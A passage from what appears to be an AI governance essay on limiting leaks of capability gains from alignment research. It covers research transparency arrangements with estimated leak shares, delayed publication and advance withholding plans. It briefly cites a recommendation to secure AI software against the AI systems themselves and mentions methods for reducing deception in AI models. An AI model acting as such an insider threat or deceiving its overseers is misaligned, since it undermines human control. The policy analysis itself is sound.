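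Moving resources to safety research does not stop efficiency gains, because some safety research produces them. The AI Futures Project models a rule under which companies devote at least 25% of their compute to safety, and assumes that this advances capability as much as using another 5% for capability research. This guess implies that compute used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as compute used for capability research, which is a large effect if a company moves most of its research to safety. Revenue from selling more AI services can also pay for larger training runs. Somebody would also have to decide which research counts as safety. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find that very difficult, because most projects will mix safety and capability work and companies know far more about them than regulators do.

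### Limiting who sees the results

Restricting access lowers q. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings, meaning those that help both safety and dangerous capability, only with people who work on safeguards. National AI safety institutes could pass on these findings. Clymer and colleagues focus on theft. One of their recommendations, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, is that developers should be able to protect critical AI software from intruders, insiders and the AI systems themselves by the time AI agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. They warn that this level of security will take years to build.

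Security protects model weights better than it protects methods. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* would limit data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. Copying a one-terabyte model would then take almost 12 days, but a description of a new optimiser would get out at once. The plan also gives very rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under different arrangements. The last column of the table uses each guess as q in the high-cost case.

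| Arrangement | How it works | Share leaked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public can see nearly all research | 67% | 2.0 points |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 1.4 points |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | 14% | 0.4 points |

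The shares are averages over many kinds of progress, including large datasets that are hard to pass on, so a short, general method would probably leak more often than the table shows. The strictest arrangement still reduces the harm by almost four fifths compared with total transparency, though few researchers would accept its conditions.

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency despite the leaks. It fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and it thinks outsiders will find mistakes in a company's safety arguments only if they can see the research. Sharing every algorithm would also remove much of the reason to race for new ones. Its main protection against leaks is to slow the development of new algorithms. Total transparency makes sense if there is already a US-Chinese agreement, but a single laboratory that published everything today would spread its discoveries without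 slowing anyone else's research.

Restricting access to research can also make it less reliable. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes working for months on a report about the risks inside AI companies while only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When more people could, they raised many new considerations. An alignment method that only a few people have checked is more likely to contain a mistake, and a laboratory that relied on it could lose more than it gained from secrecy. Guest and colleagues agree that narrow sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it makes findings harder to scrutinise and build on. It is easiest to justify when a laboratory can separate the efficiency gain and restrict only that part.

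### Delaying publication

Holding the method back helps by shortening the laboratory's lead over others. In the low-harm case, another team would publish within four months, so a four-month delay removes almost all of the harm. In the high-harm case, a one-year delay removes about half. Postponing the research would remove as much, but holding back only the method lets the laboratory use the alignment result in the meantime.

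In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker first and publishes once a fix exists. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns against assuming that this practice suits AI research. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends partly on whether a defence is possible and whether attackers would find the knowledge anyway. No software update can undo an efficiency gain. Delaying publication helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare, for instance by lowering a compute threshold or locating small clusters, and they can do that only if someone tells them about the method. The laboratory would therefore have to inform a government early, which increases the risk of a leak.

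A long delay also holds back other alignment researchers if they need the method. But a laboratory can reverse a decision to delay, unlike a decision to publish. A short delay is therefore a reasonable default when the efficiency gain is surprisingly large, until somebody has estimated how soon others would find the method.

### Deciding beforehand what to withhold

Before an AI system starts work, a laboratory could also write down which results it will publish and which it will hold back. For example, it might promise to publish any method for reducing deception in AI models, and to hold for review any method that cuts training compute by a factor of more than 1.5 at two model sizes. Researchers would have less opportunity to talk themselves into publishing an impressive discovery, and the AI system could sort its results into the two groups as it worked.

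Related proposals would make such a plan easier for others to check. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment papers should routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique could help people misuse AI. The assessment could also state how much compute the technique saves. Guest and colleagues want projects to explain in detail why they reduce risk, and want outside critics to challenge the explanation. One AI Futures Project proposal would have auditors estimate how much a company could gain from the capability insights in its safety research. That estimate would also help a laboratory decide whether to release a method.

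The main objection is that nobody knows in advance what a research project will find. METR's questions to AI companies had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, which left little room to discover problems that nobody had thought of. A withholding plan could similarly hide a result that later proves essential for safety, or release an insight whose effect on efficiency nobody recognised. Gan's results concern compute budgets rather than publication, but they also suggest that fixed rules do the most harm when safety research might advance capability. A plan would therefore work better if it covered only measured compute savings above a stated size and if a reviewer outside the project could change the decision. The reviewer would need to understand the method, so each review would add at least one more person who could leak it.
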